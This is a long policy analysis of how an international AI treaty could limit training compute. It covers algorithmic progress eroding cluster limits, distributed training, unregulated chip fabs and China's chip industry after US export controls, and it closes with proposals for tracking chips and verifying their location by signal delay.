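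The weakest part of the objection is its allowance for better algorithms. A tenfold improvement over 50 years would be far slower than past progress. If algorithms improved threefold every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a tenfold improvement would take just over two years.

### How better algorithms shrink the margin

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor $r$ each year. If 16 H100s need $T_0$ years to reach that capability today, then after $t$ years they need

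$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{r^{t}}.$$

The table applies this to the two runs above, at 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers, every time would be half as long.

| Years from now | Match a $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model, $r=3$ | Same model, $r=10$ | Match a $10^{24}$ FLOP model, $r=3$ | Same model, $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 years | 2,000 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 660 years | 200 years | 16 months | 5 months |
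| 2 | 220 years | 20 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 73 years | 2 years | 8 weeks | 35 hours |
| 4 | 24 years | 10 weeks | 18 days | 3.5 hours |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, then in about seven years 16 H100s could train a model that matches a 2025 frontier model, with the training run taking no more than a year. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, this would be possible in a little over three years.

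To keep the original margin, a regulator would have to shrink the permitted cluster just as fast. At the threefold rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. It would fall to a single consumer PC one to two years later, if an H100 has three to ten times a PC's capacity. Scher and colleagues warn of this outcome. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

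These projections are only as accurate as the rate they assume. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and co-authors on language models. MIRI says the trend appears much faster in newer data but gives no number. Other measures can give very different rates. Alexander reports that the cost of AI output per token (a word or piece of a word) falls about fortyfold a year. Cheaper chips contribute to that fall, so it is not an estimate of progress in training, but it makes a tenfold rate less far-fetched as a test.

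The table may also be too pessimistic. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps huge training runs but does little for small ones. If that is right, 16 H100s would benefit much less than the average suggests, and the margin would last longer. But progress also comes in jumps. Ho and co-authors credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed, equal to about two years of normal progress. If a regulator lowered the limits on a fixed schedule, the next jump of this kind would leave them too high.

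### Small clusters linked over the internet

The four-year figure assumes that one cluster works alone. If several clusters could share a training run efficiently, the time would fall roughly in proportion to their number. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of sharing a run. In distributed training, one developer spreads the run over several clusters. In decentralized training, a community of contributors supplies the hardware, so there is no single owner for a regulator to approach.

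Linking small sites to get around the limit would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but somebody would have to notice it.

Training across linked sites is still well behind the frontier. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents, but nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs. Alexander says the biggest successful decentralized run used dedicated AI chips at separate sites and reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

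That is reassuring if the worry is a frontier model, but less so for MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because 0.1% of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is $5 \times 10^{23}$, already half the ceiling. Rahman, who works at MIRI, found in a simulation that the 16-chip limit alone would not stop linked small sites from passing $10^{24}$ FLOP, and he proposes also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. His result is a forecast, extrapolated from smaller published experiments, but a treaty that relied on the cluster limit alone would depend on that forecast being wrong.

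*The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit as a possible first response. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, which would require more intrusive tracking. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although a competent violator might disguise them. They could also leave the search to intelligence agencies.

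### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Consumer hardware is the largest stock of computing power that no proposal would put in monitored facilities. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. Each device is much less useful than its speed suggests, because its memory is limited and passing data between devices causes delays. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

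The estimate holds for one level of capability and one year. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed would drop to between 0.6 and 1.1% after two years and to between 0.2 and 0.4% after three. A ceiling as low as MIRI's would also be easier to break by linking devices than Plan A's. If "frontier" means $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the losses from linking devices stay the same, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take only 0.01 to 0.02% of the world's devices. That is still a very large number of machines, but it is no longer obvious that the whole world would notice someone collecting them.

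High-end gaming cards are a more practical substitute than phones. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines what a buyer could do with a large stockpile of them. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center chips and offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. However, data center chips are about three times faster at training large models, and IAPS expects that lead to grow to about five times by 2035. It concludes that a large stockpile could support significant AI development but wouldn't keep pace with the most advanced work. Such a stockpile matters more for export controls that leave gaming cards out than for a cluster limit that counts them, as the one in MIRI's draft appears to.

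### Reinforcement learning and inference

Most of a large model's training has traditionally been pretraining, in which it learns from huge datasets. A limit on pretraining alone would not cover two other uses of compute. Developers can improve a pretrained model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at a task. They can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, without changing the model, as OpenAI has done since its o-series models.

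MIRI's draft covers reinforcement learning because its definition of a training run includes any process that adjusts a model's weights. Scher and colleagues set the separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for older models because 50 to 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using those published models, but a treaty might stop people from making large changes to them.

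The cluster limit does little to enforce this rule. Sixteen H100s can perform $10^{23}$ FLOP in about five months, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. The owner of a permitted cluster could start with a strong published model and exceed the rule's limit well within a year. This is an easier way to misuse hardware outside the monitored facilities than training a new model from scratch.

Inference doesn't count toward any of the draft's training thresholds. The limit on FLOP per second still restricts it, because that limit applies to whatever a cluster computes. Sixteen chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model, or run one copy on a problem for a limited time. Uncounted inference is therefore mainly a concern inside the monitored facilities, where inspectors would have to judge what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues admit that an innovation that got much more out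 of inference or further training could put the agreement at risk with little warning.

### Whether to restrict research as well

If algorithms keep improving, no fixed limit on hardware stays safe, so MIRI's draft would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and advances in designing and making AI chips. For the most dangerous topics, the draft would also forbid funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

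Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. Besides interviewing researchers, the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper's precedents include the American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody produces it, and the export controls that held back private cryptography until 1996. The cryptography example is doubtful because the government had already failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

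Enforcement would probably work best against large laboratories that need many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different approach to AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. Such an approach could make the limits on compute useless, and inspectors would be least likely to find research on it.

Plan A, by contrast, requires companies to publish what they discover, even though it tries to slow algorithmic progress and to advance mainly by adding compute. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that this would eventually give everyone an algorithm that works on modest hardware. He pointed to the transformer, which Google published and OpenAI and Anthropic then built on. A Plan A author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. He was open to stricter rules if governments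 had the will and someone found a way to limit the damage.

Another participant objected that secrecy would keep an extremely efficient algorithm from everyone except the American and Chinese governments, the two parties best able to break the agreement. If their officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. The critic accepted that this would be very dangerous, but still preferred secrecy to publication because it might gain time.

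A compromise proposed in the same discussion is to restrict compute heavily but let research continue. Its proponent hopes this would gain 15 to 30 years, but it can't if algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year. After 15 years they would be 14 million times more efficient, and 16 H100s could train a model to match a 2025 frontier model in little more than an hour. For that training to take a year instead, algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 1.7-fold a year over the same 15 years.

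The proponent expects a substantial slowdown, because researchers with fewer chips could run fewer experiments. That is plausible, particularly if most improvements help only at large scale. But nobody has tested it by cutting off the supply of chips, and a government that relied on it would not find out whether it was right until after the agreement had begun.

Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that the hardware limits will eventually fail. He argues that once academic-grade equipment can train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because either could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Modest measures could delay that point, but preventing it might take authoritarian controls or an economic slowdown. He expects the signatories to have a few decades at most before the limits fail.

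## How weak rules could let unregulated chip producers multiply

New factories could add to the number of chips outside a regime, and better algorithms let people do more with those chips. If some chip makers operate outside the rules, limits on declared chips would apply to a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Tight limits might speed this up by making unregulated chips more valuable.

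### The argument and its premises

The worry depends on five premises:

1. An agreement restricts AI chips or their use, which leaves some buyers with less computing power than they would pay for.
2. Somebody outside the rules can make AI chips, or can acquire the equipment and skill to do so.
3. The agreement doesn't stop them.
4. Their chips reach buyers without passing through a monitored facility.
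5. Their output adds up until the unmonitored chips together can do what the agreement forbids.

Parts of this argument appear in the literature. Scher and colleagues want to prevent unmonitored supply chains, and they worry that a state could build up production and then leave the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss secret fabs and how chips could escape control. Neither paper claims that an agreement's own restrictions would create new producers, or that those producers' output would keep growing until the limits had little effect. Those two steps are a reconstruction, and the best evidence on them comes from American export controls, which differ from a treaty in important ways.

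How much unregulated chip production matters depends on how much training compute an agreement allows. MIRI's draft caps training at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would perform in about 23 days. Repeating one of the largest training runs of late 2025 in four months would take about 100,000 H100s at that speed. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's, so 35 wafers would yield 1,000 chips even if half the processors were faulty. A single small production line could therefore make enough chips to reach MIRI's ceiling, if it could make chips of that quality. Growth in unregulated output matters more under an agreement with a high ceiling, such as Plan A.

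### When it pays to build a fab outside the rules

A company or government considering an unregulated fab would compare what it could earn with what it might lose. In the simplest version, it builds the fab if

$$R > C + pF,$$

where $R$ is the expected revenue, $C$ the cost of building and running the fab, $p$ the probability of detection and $F$ the penalty, expressed in money. The figures below are invented to show how the condition works. They assume sales of 500,000 chips, at $30,000 each in an ordinary market and $50,000 each when an agreement has made chips scarce. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

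| Situation | $R$ | $C$ | $pF$ | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prices, no agreement | 15 | 20 | 0 | No |
| Scarcity, no enforcement | 25 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Scarcity, 50% chance of a penalty of 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | No |
| Scarcity, 20% chance of a penalty of 20 | 25 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Scarcity, 50% chance of a penalty of 20, subsidy of 10 | 25 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

In this example, the agreement makes unregulated production profitable by raising the price of chips, and good inspection makes it unprofitable again. Profit also depends on when inspectors find the fab. The table is based on the producer selling all its chips before anyone catches it. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding the fab, and any discovery came before the first sale, expected revenue would fall from 25 to 20 and the project would no longer be profitable.

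States are a bigger problem than companies because they can subsidize unprofitable fabs. A government that wants chips for its army, or wants to stop depending on a rival, may build fabs that lose money every year.

### Four gaps in the rules

An agreement could leave out a state that already makes AI chips or their parts. A coalition of American allies, the starting point of Belfield's design, would not cover Huawei or its Chinese suppliers. A deal that bound only the United States and China would not cover the fabs in Taiwan, the memory makers in South Korea or the lithography company in the Netherlands. The United States has a lot of influence over those three places, but an agreement that relied on that influence would need their continued cooperation.

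Members might also be free to build unlimited fabs. Even if inspectors counted every chip, a government that left the agreement would keep its fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals suggests that this omission is common. Only two proposals, one of them MIRI's draft, include caps on chip production or export controls on fab equipment. Three others include fab inspections. According to the comparison, none of the eight includes all three measures, although MIRI's draft comes close because it would monitor production facilities.

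Chip designers could also get around the definition of an AI chip. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links but nearly the same computing speed for AI. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* reported in 2023 that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of them, and concluded that the limits were too loose to hold China back.

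The government dropped the link test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes far more slowly than an H100 but has more memory, so it is good at running models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders from three Chinese companies for over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion.

MIRI's draft would handle the H800 well. Scher and colleagues see no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they add up the computing speed of a whole cluster instead of relying on a label. This method counts an H800 as a full H100, but it counts an H20 as only about 15% of one, so someone could own more than 100 H20s without exceeding the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. That cluster would have about eight times the memory of 16 H100s, which is another reason to consider the memory limit that Rahman proposed for linked small sites.

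Definitions of manufacturing processes have the same weakness. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how the Chinese memory maker CXMT escaped American controls without changing how it made its chips. The 2023 rules measured the relevant circuit feature in a new way, which put CXMT just outside the restricted range. The company also renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nanometers to 19.

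Finally, even if an agreement covered every fab, inspections could be poor. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, had two fabs joined by an overhead track that could carry wafers between them. One fab was on a US list of restricted companies, but the other could import advanced tools because it claimed to make only older kinds of chips. In a similar case, an unlisted startup was building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted maker of advanced chips. Companies could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them to a restricted fab later. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should assume they can't control how a Chinese fab uses equipment once it is in the country.

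That conclusion goes too far for a treaty with inspections. The American controls relied largely on what buyers declared, and a treaty inspector standing in the fab would notice an overhead track. Finding out what is on the wafers is harder. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which looks at tampering with chips between design and production, finds that no single check gives enough protection and recommends combining several, with neutral verifiers and ways to share data without revealing trade secrets. An inspector who only needs to count AI chips has an easier job, because today's AI chips are recognizable by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits for matrix multiplication.

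### How MIRI's draft would control production

Scher and colleagues would have monitors follow new AI chips from the fab until they are installed in a declared facility. They would monitor the production of processors and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly. If monitors couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them. Chips are harder to monitor this way because a box of them fits in any van and their function isn't visible from outside. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

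The trade rules differ for chips and for the equipment that makes them:

| Item | Transfer to a member | Transfer to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Usually approved, and tracked | Usually refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Requires consensus of the Executive Council | Usually refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | Unrestricted | Requires permission and tracking |

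The rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce them for many. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned that a state could join the agreement, build a supply chain with other members' help and then withdraw. Before approving a sale of equipment, the council would assess how likely the buyer is to divert it or leave the agreement. The council could also cap annual production of AI chips at a level that would let members replace old chips and expand modestly, but not prepare for breakout.

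If a state left the agreement and had a fab that could make 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would have 100,000 new ones in about ten weeks. It would also keep the chips in its monitored facilities, which would probably matter more on the first day. The fab would become important later, because the state could use it to expand and to replace chips that other countries had disabled. Destroying the state's data centers would set it back much less if it could make its own chips.

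The rules govern sales and transfers, so the equipment rule wouldn't apply to a company that built its own lithography machines and used them in its own fab. Preventing that would depend on monitors and the draft's ban on research into better chip fabrication. The distinction between equipment for AI chips and equipment for other chips is also unreliable, since the same machine can often make both. If members could trade freely in equipment "for phone chips", they could recreate the American loophole that Patel and colleagues describe, unless inspectors tracked the machines afterward.

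The need for consensus causes another problem, because either the United States or China could veto a production cap, even one aimed at its own fabs, and could block the other's purchases of new equipment. The United States could therefore keep the most advanced Dutch machines out of China indefinitely, and China could stop deliveries to new fabs in Arizona. That might make the arrangement stable if both governments wanted to freeze production where it was. But China is behind in chipmaking and would be giving up its chance to catch up.

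### Chinese production since 2022

China is the best test of whether restrictions lead new producers to emerge. During the first Trump administration, the United States stopped Huawei from using TSMC's fabs and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China. In October 2022, it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Chinese companies wanted far more computing power than they could legally buy.

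China's domestic production has grown quickly. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and that Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Nvidia held 90% or more of the market before 2023. By June 2026, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's market for AI servers.

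The absolute numbers are much less certain. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 805,000. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP cites US officials who expected at most about 200,000. This fourfold gap suggests that outsiders can't measure production well without access to the fabs.

For 2026, Chan reports expected output of 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips and a plan by its rival Cambricon to deliver 500,000 AI chips. The Ascend 950 design performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to the Korean article OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*. That is half an H100, so 750,000 of them come to

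$$750{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 380{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents.}$$

A year's output of Huawei's main chip is small by the standards of the American frontier, less than the 470,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's Project Rainier campus alone. But it would fill nearly 24,000 clusters of the largest size that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

Manufacturing capacity is the main short-term bottleneck. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes fine circuits with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. Chan says this severely reduces the yield, meaning the share of chips on a wafer that work, and raises the cost of each chip. SMIC doesn't publish its yields for AI chips. In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported only rumors that its yields for large processors were poor, and estimated that China was about five years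 behind in advanced processors. SMIC and other Chinese fabs still aim to increase their advanced output fivefold within one or two years.

Memory is the other bottleneck, because no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume. China does make plenty of ordinary memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, describes three CXMT fabs with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month each, and expansion plans that could bring the total above 600,000. CXMT planned to move 20% of its memory capacity to HBM in 2026, which would be about 60,000 wafers a month at its present size, but it apparently hasn't done so yet.

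Huawei's latest chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold under Huawei's own brand names, and the company hasn't disclosed who makes the memory or where. A source told Reuters that some Chinese companies buy foreign HBM on the gray market, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). A monitor trying to trace Huawei's production would therefore have trouble tracing even its HBM, which only three companies are known to make in large quantities.

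Rising prices suggest that some demand for AI chips is unmet. CNews reported in September 2026 that prices of Chinese AI chips had risen 20 to 50% in two months. An Ascend 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 80,000 by the time of the report. Higher memory costs explain part of the increase, so it isn't a precise measure of unmet demand. Still, buyers were willing to pay the higher prices for chips that perform worse than Nvidia's.

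So most of the argument's premises hold for China. Demand exceeded supply, a capable producer existed outside the American rules, the rules didn't stop it, and no foreign monitor tracks its chips. Its output is growing but still too small to make limits on the rest of the world's chips meaningless. China had advantages that few countries share, including a large domestic market and two contract chip makers founded by 2000, so this one case is weak evidence about whether producers would appear in ten other countries.

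### Did export controls speed this up or hold it back?

Chan thinks the export controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. The controls turned a long-standing ambition into a national emergency program, with Huawei coordinating fabs and equipment makers. American Affairs describes the effect on toolmakers in more detail. Chinese fabs had been reluctant to use inferior domestic tools because they had to compete with the best foreign fabs. The October 2022 controls gave them a reason to switch and greatly sped up the toolmakers' efforts. By this account, every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China by 2028, even without government support.

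Other papers emphasize what the export controls prevented. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls can at best slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC's effort to replace Nvidia and TSMC, but treats the delay as worthwhile. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues for judging the controls by their effect on AI, because their purpose was to slow Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, given smuggling and better algorithms.

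These views are partly compatible, because the controls can have increased China's effort to make chips while reducing the number it could make. Without them, Huawei could have kept using TSMC, and SMIC could have bought extreme ultraviolet machines. China would have had more and better AI chips, but less reason to develop its own tools. Beijing had already set a goal in 2014 of leading every major part of the industry by 2030, so it would have done some of this work anyway, though nobody can observe how much.

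For an international agreement, the difference between restricting chips and restricting chipmaking equipment is more useful than the overall verdict. A ban on chip sales creates a market for local producers, which a ban on equipment makes harder for them to serve. The United States imposed both, but its equipment ban had large loopholes. Patel and colleagues estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. The House committee found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that Chinese fabs could keep restricted tools running because of gaps in post-sale checks and servicing rules. MIRI's draft puts the emphasis on restricting equipment and lets members buy chips fairly freely.

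### The H200 decisions

If restricting chip sales encourages domestic production, allowing them might discourage it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used a version of this argument when he lobbied for sales to China. He said keeping American chip makers out could help their Chinese competitors.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, officials would consider each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers had to get the chips tested in the United States, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the chips were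 subject to a 25% tariff.

The Chinese government then restricted imports. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The day before, the Trump administration had moved to tighten its export rules again, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

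The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, over one and a half times that of the expected yearly output of Huawei's 950PR. China held them up during a shortage because it wanted to depend less on American technology. This is strong evidence that sales alone would not make a determined government give up its own chip industry. It is weaker evidence about companies, because Chinese internet firms evidently wanted the chips and, with free access to them, might have bought fewer from Huawei. Beijing's import restrictions suggest that it expected this.

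AI Frontiers argued against the sales on different grounds. It said China couldn't make enough chips for itself in 2025, let alone for export, so the United States had no foreign market share to defend. It added that Huawei's own schedule had no chip competitive with the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, says Huawei has since moved that date up by three quarters and now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. This is Huawei's own claim, and mass-producing the chip would be harder than having one ready.

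A treaty that promised members a supply of chips would face the same distrust. American policy on chip sales to China changed several times between 2022 and 2026, so a government would hesitate to close its fabs in return for promised imports. It might be more willing to let its fabs be monitored than to close them.

### What a new producer would have to overcome

China has made some progress toward breaking ASML's monopoly, which is the usual reason for thinking that unregulated producers can't catch up. Chinese scientists completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, and Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

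The monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines does less to protect an agreement that sets a low ceiling on training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, which TSMC made with a 7-nanometer process and without those machines. SMIC has a roughly comparable process. An outsider with older equipment would struggle to compete with today's frontier models, but it could more easily exceed MIRI's ceiling, which is far below GPT-4.

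For a large state, getting money is a smaller obstacle than gaining experience. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes that running a fab requires many engineers with practical knowledge that takes years to gain. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into its semiconductor industry, which still depends on foreign tools for its best processes. Few other countries could spend that much. A company without state support would also need investors willing to wait years for a product that might be illegal by the time it was ready.

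Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. As algorithms improve, smaller numbers of simpler chips become dangerous, and a secret fab becomes more practical. They add that a fab would still be easier to find than a data center full of its chips, so searches for hidden data centers would fail before searches for hidden fabs.

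Their judgment is plausible, but it applies only to fabs that have to be kept secret. Huawei's suppliers have operated openly under their government's protection, and fabs in a country outside a treaty could do the same. Treaty members would know about these fabs and would have to decide how to respond. The Shenzhen prototype also suggests that development is easier to conceal than production. The public learned of the machine only in December 2025, months after it was completed, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A secret project could do years of research in one building and become conspicuous only when it started ordering materials for mass production.

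Strict rules would also raise the reward for producing chips outside the agreement. If a treaty halved the legal supply of chips, the price of unregulated ones would rise, and so would $R$ in the entry condition. Better inspection raises $p$, but perhaps not enough to offset the higher reward. An agreement can limit the rise in $R$ by restricting certain uses of chips more than their supply. Under MIRI's draft, a company that only wants to run existing models could rent monitored chips, so it would have little reason to buy from an illegal fab. The remaining customers would mostly want chips for forbidden uses. They might pay a lot, but there would be fewer of them, and a fab needs large sales to recover its costs.

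### Monitoring, halting or dismantling production

Scher and colleagues describe a ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitors can't track production or prevent smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a production halt as the worst case and consider it feasible, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and equipment suppliers would have to comply.

Unlike monitoring, a halt to AI chip production would leave no new chips to divert between the factory and the data center, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out. But inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips. A halt would also create scarcity that rewards producers outside the agreement, and members would lose the medical, scientific and commercial benefits of additional computing power.

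If governments stopped production by closing the fabs, they would mostly hurt the makers of phones, PCs and other products that use the same fabs. Stopping advanced packaging and HBM production instead, which mainly serve AI chips, would do much less damage to other industries. It would also be easier to reverse, because the fabs would still be there.

Some people who favor a long pause would go further and dismantle the supply chain. In the online discussion of Plan A, one participant proposed destroying many existing AI chips, the most advanced fabs, the extreme ultraviolet machines and the equipment used to build those machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to use them. Governments would compensate the companies. In another version, governments would buy back chips that nobody had accounted for. Supporters argue that inspectors can check for new fabs more easily than for forbidden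 research. They also argue that the race could not resume at full speed if the pause collapsed, because without the factories, a government that left the agreement would first have to rebuild an industry, which would give other governments time to react.

One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that it could help a secret project get ahead. A project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't gain much of an advantage in a world with many times that number in monitored facilities. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same project might be far ahead, and over ten years it could make up for its limited hardware with better algorithms. Another participant replied that such a project couldn't replace its chips as they failed. And unless it quickly created an extraordinarily powerful AI, it would have to build robots and factories to use its lead, and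 other countries would see them.

The objection is serious because inspectors would probably miss some hidden chips. Dismantling would make new fabs slower to build but old hidden chips more valuable. It would make sense if governments were confident that they had found nearly all existing chips but doubted that the agreement would last. Monitored production would make sense if they expected the agreement to last but were less sure that they had found nearly all the chips, because a large legal stock makes a small hidden one less important.

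Scher and colleagues choose monitoring chips over destroying them. They accept that destroying chips would delay a breakout, because a violator would first have to learn to make them, which is slow and conspicuous. But they think monitors can track chips and check their use, so they doubt that the extra time justifies shutting everything off. Governments could also leave the choice open, because monitoring requires them to locate every fab, packaging plant and lithography machine, and they would need the same list to shut production down.

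## Following chips from the factory to the data center

Even if monitors count every AI chip at the packaging plant, they still have to know where each one goes next. Before it reaches a data center, a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor, a freight company and a reseller, often in several countries, and someone could divert it at any handover. No international system tracks chips along this route. American export controls are the closest real test, but they are designed to keep chips from certain buyers. They don't account for every chip in the world, least of all those in the United States.

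### From the packaging plant to the shredder

Tracking would start by giving each chip an identity. The simplest kind is a serial number printed on the case, but anyone can copy it. A cryptographic identity is much harder to fake. The maker stores a secret key in the chip's circuits and puts a matching public key in a registry. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm the signature. Because the number is different each time, an old signature can't be reused. Nvidia's data center chips have held such a key since the H100, so that customers can confirm they are using genuine hardware.

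Monitors would also have to count rejected chips, because otherwise a plant could keep working chips out of the registry by recording them as faulty.

The registry entry would list the chip's type, speed, memory and first owner. At each sale, the seller would remain responsible for the chip until the buyer confirmed receipt. If a distributor received 800 chips and its customers confirmed 720, it would have to produce the other 80 or explain where they went. When the chips reached a data center, the operator would switch them on, have each one answer a challenge, and record its building and server.

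After that, inspectors would make spot checks. If $m$ chips are missing from a site that should have $N$, and inspectors look for $n$ of them at random, the chance of noticing is about

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}.$$

Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from a site of 100,000. Inspectors who check for 300 chips picked at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if only 16 are missing, enough for the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, they would have to check for about 17,000 to have the same chance. Spot checks therefore work much better against large diversions than small ones. Inspectors could instead challenge every chip electronically, which takes little effort, but they would then need a way to confirm that the chips that respond are in the building.

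The last record is proof that the chip was destroyed. If owners of 100,000 chips could write off 5% of them each year without a check, 5,000 chips a year might end up elsewhere, enough for more than 300 clusters of 16. MIRI's draft would prevent this by having inspectors certify each destruction. A chip that no longer works can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove its identity, so inspectors would have to identify it by its markings, or by physical details recorded at the plant, before watching it be shredded.

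### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures the time $t$ until the signed answer comes back. The signal has made the trip twice, so the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \text{ km/ms} \times t}{2}.$$

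An owner might say that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. If a server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is within 400 kilometers, assuming the signals travel through fiber-optic cable. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in China. A cautious regulator would allow for a radio link, which carries signals at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond, but that only raises the limit to 600 kilometers.

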